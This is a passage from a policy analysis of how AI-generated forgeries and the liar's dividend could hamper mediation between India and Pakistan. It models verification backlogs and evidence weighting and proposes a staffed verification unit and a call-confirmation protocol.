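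The public's confusion also affects the people a mediator's staff would normally consult. Ruhee Neog, who directs the Institute of Peace and Conflict Studies, an Indian research institute, recalls in *A Live-Streamed Crisis* that respected Indian analysts were unusually quiet in May 2025. Neog, afraid of spreading fakes, relied on official Indian briefings while watching what Pakistan's establishment put out. A friend in Jammu sent a panicked message during a blackout, and local WhatsApp groups urged people to hoard supplies that were not running short. An embassy that calls its usual contacts at such a time may hear only the government's account or a rumour.

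### A queue of items to check

Suppose a mediator's crisis staff receives 12 items an hour, including video clips, satellite images, alleged intercepts and reports of troop movements, but can check only 10. The backlog grows by two items an hour and reaches 24 after 12 hours. An item arriving at that point waits 2.4 hours to be checked. On 9 May, a delay that long would have taken up more than two-fifths of the time between Vance's call and the strike on Nur Khan.

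If *a* items arrive each hour and staff can clear only *c*, the wait after *t* hours is *t* × (*a* − *c*) ÷ *c*. A few extra items can therefore cause long delays. Staff who can clear ten items an hour keep up easily when nine arrive. If three fakes an hour are added, after 12 hours the wait is 2.4 hours, even if every fake is obvious once someone looks at it. When the fakes stop, staff reduce the backlog by only one item an hour and need another 24 hours to clear it.

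Competent staff would sort items by urgency before checking them. If a first glance takes a twentieth of the effort of a full check, glancing at all 12 items uses up 0.6 of a check and leaves time for 9.4 full checks an hour. If three of the 12 could affect the next few hours, staff can deal with those at once and let the pictures of damage wait. To get past this sorting, a forger has to make the fakes look urgent. A fake launch order would look urgent, but most of the AI material of May 2025 would not.

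These numbers are only illustrative, but volume is a real problem for people who check public posts. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, reports that journalists and fact-checkers found the amount of AI content about that year's war in Iran unprecedented and overwhelming. A mediator's staff can ignore most of what fact-checkers must answer, so they should have much less to check.

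### What the possibility of forgery does to a genuine tape

Suppose a tape surfaces on which an official of the accused government appears to direct the attackers. Assume the chance of such a tape surfacing is 30 percent if the government is guilty, since guilty officials are often careful and their calls may not be recorded. If the government is innocent, assume the chance is 1 percent, perhaps because analysts have confused two similar voices. A mediator who thought guilt and innocence equally likely should now put the probability of guilt at 30 ÷ (30 + 1), or about 97 percent.

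If the possibility that someone forges and releases such a tape adds 10 percentage points to the chance of seeing one, whether or not the government is guilty, that chance rises to 40 percent for a guilty government and 11 percent for an innocent one. The mediator's belief in the government's guilt after seeing a tape then reaches only 40 ÷ (40 + 11), or 78 percent. Even a genuine tape is weaker evidence, because a tape has become 11 times as likely to appear against an innocent government.

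The damage depends on what the mediator believed beforehand.

| Belief in guilt before the tape | After it, if forgery is impossible | After it, with a 10-point chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 48% |
| 50% | 97% | 78% |
| 80% | 99% | 94% |

Doubt about forgery would make little difference to a government that already suspected Pakistan after Pahalgam. It matters most when a tape contradicts what the mediator expected, which is also when good evidence is most useful. Such doubt therefore pushes mediators back towards their prior beliefs, which are a poor guide to whether a state directed an attack. Testing can undo much of this effect. A test that caught nine in ten forgeries and passed every genuine tape would cut the 10 points to one and bring the belief in the middle row back to 94 percent.

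*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) measures the liar's dividend, a guilty party's benefit from being able to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, as the chance that an unsigned recording is fake even though it has passed a detector. Suppose one recording in ten is fake, nobody signs recordings, and the detector catches 90 percent of fakes while wrongly flagging 10 percent of real ones. A recording that passes then has about a 1 percent chance of being fake, so a denial is not very plausible. If better fakes cut the catch rate to 50 percent, the chance rises to 6 percent. If people also sign four in five genuine recordings, an unsigned one that passes has a 24 percent chance of being fake. Wider signing protects official footage but makes a villager's unsigned phone video easier to deny.

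### Experiments on the liar's dividend

The largest test of whether such denials work took place in the United States. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with 15,287 adults, who each read or watched a real report of an embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or claimed that the story was misinformation. These claims were invented for the experiments. Some stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others blamed political opponents.

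The two kinds of claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations after written reports. In the first experiment, the share of people unwilling to support the politician fell from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Three of four comparisons showed no reliable effect after video. The exception was blaming opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in an experiment just after the 2022 elections. In the remaining experiment, claiming misinformation did not do significantly better than a plain denial, so it may give politicians little that a denial doesn't.

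A smaller German experiment did find an effect for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after the false claim and 3.0 each after the apology. People who read the false claim were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated, but that belief accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. Much of the rest may have come from the apology, which admitted the offence.

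Neither study tested officials, or a public in the middle of a military crisis. The results bear mainly on whether a leader can disown a genuine recording in front of voters. Governments that publish an intercept often release a transcript, and Schiff and colleagues found denials most effective against text. Footage shot at night in a border village is rarely sharp, and poor quality may also make genuine recordings less credible. Visual distortions lowered the credibility of videos in the three online experiments of *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026).

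Sudan's civil war has produced both a forged order and a false denial. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared a recording in which the army chief, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that AI had generated it. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 106 of the most popular comments and found that 82 percent expressed distrust of the post and 9 percent expressed trust. Only about a tenth of the reasons for distrust mentioned AI, while far more concerned the presenter's motives. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended the order.

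In July 2023 a Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, claimed that an authentic leaked conversation was AI-generated. Of 105 comments, 91 percent expressed distrust of him and 2 percent expressed belief. Many commenters thought AI could not produce the overlapping voices and private jokes, a reason that weakens as the software improves. People who comment on political posts are not typical of the public, but these commenters seem to have judged both recordings largely by whom they already distrusted.

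A party can benefit from calling evidence fake even if the claim fails. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court* (2026) argues that a claim of forgery can delay a trial and force expensive disputes between experts without persuading the judges. Alimardani and Rigot call the period before verification arrives an "interval of doubt". Forgers can also lengthen this interval by planting a fake for others to expose. In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to a genuine photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and the altered version circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were fabricated. Unlike a court, which can wait for the experts, a mediator may have to ask for a ceasefire before they finish.

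### Reasons to doubt that fakes would change much

No known deepfake altered mediation in May 2025. Fabricated apologies and admissions of defeat circulated while Vance and Rubio were making their calls, but Vance acted on secret intelligence and Rubio dealt with people he could phone directly.

Mediators also usually care more about restoring calm than about judging who is right. Yusuf and Zeb write that in 2001–02 Washington sympathised with India as a victim of terrorism, but its overriding objective was to prevent a war, which would also have disrupted its campaign in Afghanistan. A government with that priority can press both sides to stop without deciding which recording is real. Officials also have experience with deception, including false claims of responsibility, an impostor on the telephone and reports of six missiles that were probably never fired.

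These are good arguments that a fake video on social media would be unlikely to deceive Washington about who carried out an attack or where an army was, but they are weaker in other respects.

The absence of a known case is limited evidence that none occurred, because little of the 2025 diplomacy is public. Clary could not establish whether the Iranian and Saudi ministers who visited both capitals passed on anything important. If an agent had handed a forged order to an intelligence service, outsiders might never learn of it. This secrecy is a reason for uncertainty, but it is not evidence that such a forgery was passed on.

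American intelligence also helps only if India and Pakistan act on it. Vance's warning was broadly accurate, but Modi replied by promising to hit harder. Even mediators who know that a recording is fake have to persuade a government whose voters have already heard it, and they may not be able to reveal how they know.

A mediator that mainly wants calm still needs facts. In January 2002 Pakistan's crackdown on militants gave India a face-saving reason to hold back, and Washington then pressed India hard to de-escalate. Such a bargain requires some agreement about which groups were responsible. A forged tape blaming someone else could delay the bargain even if Washington did not believe it, because Pakistan's government could cite the tape as a reason to postpone arrests.

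Mediators' past success in coping with crude falsehoods may also overstate how well they would handle synthetic ones. Staff can expose an old video by finding the earlier copy, but a newly generated scene has no earlier copy to find. Fakes are more likely to slow a mediator than to mislead it, because they make the rivals' leaders harder to persuade. The main exception is a forged message or order that reaches one government privately.

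### Pakistan between the United States and Iran, 2026

The sceptical case relies heavily on American satellites and listening posts. In 2026 Pakistan, which has nothing comparable, mediated between the United States and Iran after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February. Pakistan could carry messages and confirm who sent them, but it could not use its own observations to tell a worried government that a report was false, as Washington did in 1987.

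The war produced a dispute that such a mediator could not easily settle. On 28 February American strikes hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts abroad immediately called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot report that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic. The Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, which made the accusation easier to believe.

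Pakistan could pass on an offer without first deciding whether the photograph was real. That supports the sceptics, as does Pakistan's ability to mediate at all amid so much fabrication. The photograph mattered more to the people each government had to answer to. Alimardani and Rigot write about the denial of atrocities, and their cases concern public belief, so the cases cannot show whether any fake delayed or distorted a private message. They described the war as continuing at the end of July, but a war can outlast mediation for many reasons unrelated to forgery.

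The case is therefore a weak test of whether synthetic evidence can deceive, but a better test of how far a mediator and one party can depend on the other party to verify claims. The United States could check Iranian claims with its own sensors, while Iran and Pakistan had far fewer means of checking American ones. If a forged American order had alarmed Tehran, Pakistan could have asked Washington for a denial, but Tehran would have had to trust the government that was bombing it.

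### A genuine attack and a forged order

The following crisis is invented. Gunmen kill 30 people at a railway station in Jammu, and India blames a group based in Pakistan. Someone who wants a war then gives an Indian informant a 40-second recording. In it, the cloned voice of a Pakistani general orders a missile unit to leave its garrison and be ready to fire by dawn. The informant believes it is real.

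| Hour | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attack takes place | The same |
| 3 | India blames the group; both armies raise their alert | The same; American staff save dated images of both sides' missile garrisons |
| 6 | Indian intelligence receives the recording | The same |
| 7 | India tells Washington that Pakistan is readying missiles | Washington asks which unit, where and when, and India answers without naming its source |
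| 8 | India disperses its own missiles as a precaution | Analysts find the launchers still in their garrison; the US embassy rings the Pakistani army on a number it already holds, and the army denies the order |
| 9 | Pakistan sees the dispersal and sends out its launchers | Washington tells India that it sees no movement but cannot rule out an order, and asks it to wait for the next satellite pass |
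| 11 | American satellites see the Pakistani launchers leave; Washington warns India, which takes this as confirmation | The launchers have still not moved; the recording leaks to Indian television |
| 12 | India's leaders discuss striking before dawn | Crowds demand action; Washington says publicly that it has seen no unusual missile movements |
| 14 | India strikes the launchers | India's missiles stay where they are, and talks turn to arrests over the station attack |

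In the unchecked version Washington mistakes the Pakistani dispersal, an indirect result of the recording, for confirmation of it.

The checks in the other column cannot prove the order false. Suppose analysts at first think it equally likely to be real or forged, and expect three in four real orders to produce visible movement by hour 11. Seeing no movement lowers the chance that the order is real from 50 percent to 20. If cloud would hide the movement half the time, the chance falls only to 38 percent. India's leaders might not accept either figure while Pakistani missiles are within minutes of their cities, so the request to wait has to include a definite time for the next report.

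A cleverer forger would wait until Pakistan had moved its launchers. After a massacre in Jammu, Pakistan might send them out at hour 4 because it expects Indian retaliation. A forged recording that reaches India at hour 6 would then seem to explain movements that American satellites could confirm. If the general on the recording gives the order at hour 5, dated images would show that the launchers left an hour earlier. If the recording gives no clear time, staff would have to look for other evidence, such as the raw signal or the unit's own radio traffic, and tell India that the movement is real but its purpose is unknown.

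## The verification capacity a mediator would need

In the invented Jammu crisis, India held back because American staff had saved dated images of Pakistan's missile garrisons, had a trusted phone number for Pakistan's army and could say when they would next report. A mediating government has to arrange all of this before fighting starts.

### What the unit needs

| Part | What to have ready | Failure it prevents |
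|---|---|---|
| Authenticated lines | Numbers and challenge phrases for the foreign minister, national security adviser and DGMO in each capital, and for a deputy to each | A hoax threat passes as real, or nobody can reach the minister who could deny it |
| Imagery and signals | Recent dated images of missile garrisons, air bases and strike forces; agencies on notice to collect more | Analysts mistake a reaction to a forgery for proof of it |
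| Media analysts | Urdu, Hindi, Punjabi and Kashmiri, with Pashto on call | Staff trust a bad translation, or count one rumour as several reports |
| Audio and image forensics | Several detectors tested on South Asian recordings; genuine speech samples from senior officials | Staff treat a detector's score as a verdict |
| Weapons-debris experts | Photographs of parts from both arsenals; contacts who can photograph wreckage | Staff blame the wrong side for a missile |
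| One evidence chief | Authority to decide when evidence is good enough; deputies for nights | Officials give the two capitals different answers, or wait for certainty |

The mediator's phone list goes out of date faster than its other verification tools. Ministers change and travel, so each entry needs a deputy who would know whether a threat was real. Monthly test calls keep the numbers current and get private secretaries used to ending a minister's call and ringing back on the listed number to confirm who is calling.

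A mediator would need analysts who know Hindi and analysts who know Urdu. Speakers of the two languages understand each other well in conversation, but the languages use different scripts and differ in their formal vocabulary, and some forgers got these differences wrong in May 2025. Punjabi also has one script in India and another in Pakistan. Few outside governments are likely to have many Kashmiri speakers with security clearance, and clearing new ones can take months.

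Debris experts can usually work from photographs, but they may identify a weapon without learning why it landed there. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it. Experts could tell from the wreckage that the missile was Indian, but not that the launch was an accident.

Investigators also need access to prisoners and seized phones. In 2008 the United States gave more weight than ever before to sharing evidence with both sides, according to Nayak and Krepon. They recommend making American law-enforcement ties with India permanent and extending them to Pakistan. A standing agreement would matter most after an attack that killed none of the mediator's citizens, because the mediator would then have less claim to join the investigation.

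The evidence chief should not also be the envoy, who wants calm and will be tempted to reassure. How sure the chief must be before denying a report depends on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose India reports that Pakistan is readying missiles, and staff put the probability that the report is false at *p*. If denying a true report would do harm *A* and staying silent about a false one would do harm *B*, a denial is worth making when *p* is greater than *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*). If wrongly reassuring India would be nine times as harmful as leaving it alarmed by a false report, staff should be more than 90 percent sure the report is false to justify a denial. When they are less sure, the chief can still pass on a bare observation, such as that no launcher had left a certain garrison by 4 a.m.

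### Round-the-clock cover

The mediator needs six people on duty at all hours: a shift leader, an officer for the phone lines, an imagery and signals analyst, an Urdu and Punjabi analyst, a Hindi and Kashmiri analyst, and a forensics specialist. The evidence chief and the debris experts can be on call.

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. Someone on a 40-hour week who is away for 45 working days a year, for holidays, illness and training, works 1,720 hours. Each seat therefore takes 5.1 people, and six seats take 31. Two debris experts and an evidence chief with two deputies bring the total to 36.

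Few governments would pay that many people to wait for a crisis that comes every few years. A mediator would need fewer people in a short crisis, because staff can work long hours for a while.

| Length of crisis | People per seat | Hours a week each | People for six seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days, like the strikes of May 2025 | 2 | 84 | 12 |
| 18 days, from the Pahalgam attack to the ceasefire | 3 | 56 | 18 |
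| 10 months, as in 2001–02 | 5.1 | 40, with normal leave | 31 |

Eight permanent staff could keep the phone list and the images current, test detectors and run exercises. Ten people who normally do other jobs could join them in a crisis like the one in 2025, and 23 could join them in one like that of 2001–02.

The staff rota also has to cover holidays. The Mumbai attack began on the day before Thanksgiving 2008, when the American ambassadors to India and Pakistan were both home on leave and most of Washington's senior South Asia officials had left town. Most of those who noticed the first reports were duty officers in government operations centres, typically working 12-hour shifts. Nayak and Krepon also recommend scenario planning that includes senior officials.

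### What to check first

Staff should first check the items that could trigger the use of force within hours. For each item, they estimate how long they have before someone might act on it, subtract the time a check would take, and start with the item that has the least time to spare.

Suppose a recording of a launch order could lead India to act in three hours and takes two hours to check, which leaves one hour to spare. A video of a captured pilot might leave eight hours to spare, and an intercept that blames ISI for the original attack might leave two days. A photograph of a burnt hangar can wait indefinitely if no decision depends on it.

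If a check would take longer than the time available, staff should skip it and immediately tell the alarmed government what they can see and when they will next report.

Staff can still misjudge what a leader cares about. If they used one check in ten on a random item from those they ranked lowest, they would learn over time how often they rank items wrongly.

### A ladder of disclosure

Once staff have a finding, they have to decide whom to tell. Each step below reaches more people than the last and has greater drawbacks.

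1. **A private denial to one side.** This takes minutes and reveals little, as in 1987. But the other government may suspect a private deal if it finds out, and a denial that only officials have heard cannot calm a crowd.

2. **The same statement to both sides.** This guards against charges of favouritism, and the wording will survive if the two governments compare notes. But it tells the suspected side what its rival feared, and perhaps what its rival had detected.

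3. **Sanitised images.** Analysts can crop a picture, blur it or substitute a commercial image of the same place. The review takes hours, and even a blurred picture reveals something about the camera. The recipient may also suspect that AI made the image, so staff should supply the coordinates and the time and let the recipient obtain its own.

4. **Public release.** This reaches voters and journalists, but nobody can take it back, and both leaders have to respond to it.

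The mediator should normally stop at the lowest step that reaches everyone who might act on the falsehood. If the danger comes from public reaction, for example to a rumour about a nuclear site, it may need to go straight to the last step. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, made a narrow public statement of this kind after the May 2025 ceasefire. It said that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation, without judging what India had struck.

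A public verdict on blame or losses can also reduce a mediator's access. McClafferty counts face-saving narratives among the things that let both governments stop in 2025. Yun Sun, who directs the Stimson Center's China programme, said in the center's *Navigating a New Chapter* (2025) that Chinese analysts summed up the outcome as "one operation, two interpretations". If an outsider publishes a finding that discredits one of those interpretations, officials on that side have less reason to take its calls, let its attachés travel or show it wreckage and prisoners.

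This risk is partly inference, because the clearest case from 2025 was about credit for the ceasefire, not evidence. In his interview with South Asian Voices, Markey called Trump's early announcement of the ceasefire "pretty shocking" and thought Trump's framing was spoiling a result Modi could have presented as a win. A case from 2019 suggests the opposite. American officials contradicted India's claim to have shot down an F-16, and India went on working with Washington. But they spoke anonymously and five weeks after the battle, when no decision about the fighting depended on what they said.

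### Who could supply it

| Supplier | Collection | Languages | Trust in the two capitals | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strongest | Good, mostly inside its agencies | Both listen; neither thinks it neutral | High once it fears nuclear war, lower before |
| Britain | Strong signals, few satellites | Very good, with large South Asian communities | Fair in both | High, usually alongside Washington |
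| China | Strong | Adequate | High in Islamabad, very low in New Delhi | Grows as fighting spreads |
| Saudi Arabia | Limited | Many South Asian residents, few in government | Good in Islamabad, fair in New Delhi | High |
| United Arab Emirates | Some imaging satellites | Similar to Saudi Arabia | Good in both | High, if discreet |
| UN observer group | A few dozen officers near the Line of Control | Limited | Pakistan wants it; India ignores it | Bound by its mandate |
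| Laboratories and fact-checkers | Public posts and commercial images | Very good in Hindi and Urdu | Little with either government | High, with few staff |

Only the United States has the sensors to make a denial like the one in 1987 and enough standing with both governments for each to listen. Nayak and Krepon saw no obvious substitute in 2012, and that still holds.

Britain is the best source of a second opinion. Pakistan's DGMO told the British attaché the truth about Kargil in 1999, and British agencies received their own copy of the Mumbai evidence. The British government also paid for McClafferty's research, as part of a project on future nuclear crises in South Asia. But Britain relies heavily on American satellites, so its confirmation of an American finding may be based on the same images.

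China has the sensors, but India does not trust it, and Sun told the Stimson Center panel that Beijing understands this. Until 7 May 2025, China's contacts were almost entirely with Pakistan, and its calls for restraint grew stronger only as the strikes intensified. China also sells Pakistan many weapons, so a Chinese finding on India's aircraft losses would also advertise Chinese arms.

The Gulf states are better placed to relay a verified answer than to produce one. In 2021 the UAE's ambassador to the United States said that his country had helped to calm the fighting in Kashmir. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan in September 2025, which gives India a reason for caution. The United States could confirm or deny a particular report for either Gulf state, though India and Pakistan would then be trusting the United States rather than the mediator.

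The UN Military Observer Group has been in Kashmir since 1949. India has held since 1972 that the group's mandate has lapsed, and it no longer brings complaints to the group, though Pakistan still does. The observers could confirm shelling near their posts on the Pakistani side, but not a missile strike deep in either country.

Independent laboratories and fact-checkers have the necessary language skills and publish their reasoning. But according to South Asian Voices, deepfakes overwhelmed their capacity in May 2025, and the fact-checker Alt News faced lawsuits and harassment. When sending a laboratory a suspect file, a mediator could also test the laboratory's accuracy by including other files the mediator knows to be real or fake, without saying who supplied any of them. The mediator could not send secret intercepts to a laboratory.

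### American offices and posts since 2024

While synthetic evidence was getting easier to make, the US government closed or shrank the offices that tracked foreign deception. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had a budget of $61 million and more than 120 staff, shut in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate. A smaller office took over some of its work. In March 2025 the department dismissed about 80 of the new office's contractors, and in April it put all 40 remaining staff on leave, according to The Independent's *Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the new office's closure on 16 April, six days before the Pahalgam attack.

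Rubio said the office had spent millions of dollars to "silence and censor" Americans but gave no details, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, replied that closing it and other outlets ceded the field to America's adversaries. Two conservative media companies and the state of Texas had already sued the department, alleging that its grants paid for technology that could deprive right-leaning outlets of revenue. Any American official who wanted to fund fact-checkers in South Asia would probably face a similar complaint.

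The intelligence agencies cut back too. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, reduced the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved its work to other units. Her office, ODNI, describes this in a fact sheet as "refocusing" the centre's functions and eliminating redundancy. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* calls it the dismantling of the last federal body dedicated to foreign malign influence, after closures at the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the FBI, although the law forbids formally closing the centre before 2028. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, says the reassignment fragmented the work. In 2026 Gabbard assigned two officials to coordinate the response to threats to that year's elections, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*.

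These cuts matter less to a mediator in South Asia than their scale suggests. The centre's public warnings were about American elections, and the State Department office followed campaigns by countries such as Russia, China and Iran. Neither is known to have checked battle claims for diplomats during an Indian-Pakistani crisis. Other agencies handle satellites and intercepts. But the cuts dispersed people who knew how to trace a false video to its source, and a new verification unit would have wanted to hire them. The State Department also lost a place to coordinate, as Lawfare, an American website on law and security, pointed out in 2026 when the department wanted its diplomats to counter propaganda on X.

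The United States also had no ambassador in Islamabad or New Delhi during the fighting in May 2025. Donald Blome, the last ambassador to Pakistan, left on 10 January 2025, and Natalie Baker, his deputy since August 2024, has run the embassy ever since. Trump nominated her as ambassador only in November 2026, according to Prokerala's *Trump nominates Natalie Baker as US envoy to Pakistan*, and she still needs Senate confirmation.

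A long-serving acting embassy head may know her counterparts better than a new ambassador would, and Washington managed the first days of the 2008 crisis with both ambassadors away. But in 1990 the line between the embassies depended on two ambassadors who could call each other and speak with authority to their host governments.

The State Department also laid off more than 1,300 people in July 2025. A year later, former officials argued that the cuts were hurting American work on Iran and Ebola (Newhouse, 2026, *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price*). They have an interest in that conclusion, and their argument does not show how many South Asia specialists left.

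### A channel between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan could do some of this without a mediator. The simplest proposal is to add authentication to the DGMO hotline, with challenge phrases and a log of each call. An impostor would find it hard to get onto a dedicated military line, so these measures would mainly help against deception outside it. If someone rang a president or an army chief claiming to be the DGMO, an agreed phrase would expose the impostor. To guard against fake recordings of hotline calls, each side could record every call and immediately send the other a hash of its recording.

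The hotline's failures so far have been delays, which authentication would not have prevented. After the accidental missile launch of 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. On 10 May 2025, Pakistan's DGMO had to wait hours to speak to his Indian counterpart. In both cases, a duty officer on each side, with authority to confirm or deny facts but not to negotiate, would have been more useful.

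A joint protocol on suspected fakes would be more ambitious. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* proposes a hotline for reporting deepfakes, joint fact-checking and a shared version of an Indian detector. It suggests placing these within the IAEA or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a regional bloc that includes both countries. South Asian Voices has called for a bilateral or multilateral watchdog to flag AI content in real time, but has warned that governments could use such rules for censorship.

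Joint fact-checking would require each government to expose falsehoods spread by its own supporters. If the two governments shared a detector, any forger with access to it could test fakes against it before releasing them. The IAEA has expertise in radiation but no particular expertise in cloned voices. China is a leading member of the SCO, so India might doubt that organization's neutrality.

A narrower protocol has a better chance. Each government would promise to say within an hour whether its office had issued a particular statement or made a particular call. Both would benefit, because each wants the world to know when someone has impersonated its officials. Neither would have to judge the other's evidence. The two countries have a precedent for this kind of routine exchange, having swapped lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992.

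Participants in informal talks could draft such a protocol. In June 2026 Indian and Pakistani delegates met in Colombo to discuss terrorism, water and crisis communication. *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (Yousaf, 2026) cites sources who said that foreign ministry officials from both countries attended, which would make the meeting "Track 1.5", a mix of serving officials and private participants. *India, Pakistan hold backchannel talks in Colombo* (Daily FT, 2026) also mentions a round in Bangkok.

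India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, denied that India had any official part in the Colombo meeting, saying, "We really take no cognisance of these events" (*India has no role in India-Pak track 2 talks*, The Pioneer, 2026). *All Channels to Pak are Currently Closed, No Updates Expected* (Singh, 2026) names a serving Pakistani diplomat and a former Indian army chief among the participants, but no serving Indian official. In August a junior foreign minister told India's parliament that people at such meetings act privately (*Govt says Track-2 dialogues with Pakistan outside its purview*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

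Private participants can write and rehearse a procedure, but only the governments can adopt it, and official contact has barely resumed. Hindustan Times' *Pakistani minister visits India for SCO Civilisations Dialogue Forum* (2026) reports that the Pakistani minister who came to New Delhi in November 2026 was the first to visit since the fighting. The minister, Musadik Malik, proposed a joint forum to address terrorism, according to Hindustan Times' *Address terror issue through joint forum, says Pakistan minister Malik* (2026). A joint anti-terrorism mechanism that the two countries agreed on in 2006 achieved little before the Mumbai attack. Confirming telephone calls would be an easier place to start than cooperation on terrorism.

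### Objections

India's rejection of third parties would only partly limit this unit. The unit could use satellites and language analysts without New Delhi's permission, and keeping a list of telephone numbers does not commit anyone to mediation over Kashmir. India accepted American corrections in 1987 and took Vance's call in 2025, and it can continue to do such things as routine contact between friendly governments. But India could refuse to hand over a suspect file or agree on a challenge phrase, and the unit would then have to rely on what it could observe itself.

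Verification also cannot replace influence. Nayak and Krepon warned that if Indian officials stopped believing Washington could influence Pakistan's generals, they would be more inclined to strike after another attack. A mediator could accurately report that Pakistan's missiles are in their garrisons and still lack the influence to get a militant leader arrested.

A verifier can also be deceived or biased. Crises are too rare to show how often it is wrong, so it should run exercises with planted fakes, including some made by people who know its methods, and record its error rate. Bias may affect which claims it checks rather than what it finds. Markey told the Stimson Center panel that Washington had tilted towards India in the crises of 2016 and 2019. A unit with the same tilt might check every Pakistani claim and accept Indian ones unchecked, and each of its findings could still be correct.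 The unit should therefore log whose claim each check concerned, and someone outside it should read the log.

The hardest objection is that neither side may want the truth. If General Chauhan is right about why Pakistan sought a ceasefire in 2025, a mediator might have prolonged the fighting by telling Pakistan's leaders on the morning of 10 May how little their strikes had achieved. The mediator's staff can avoid this by not volunteering information about damage until the fighting stops.

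Both governments usually want to know whether missiles are about to arrive, but their interests can diverge even on this. Pakistan may move launchers so that American satellites will see them and Washington will restrain India. If Washington then tells India that the move is only a signal, Pakistan may do something harder to dismiss. The unit should report the movement and leave questions about its purpose to the envoy, who can ask Islamabad what it would take to bring the launchers back.
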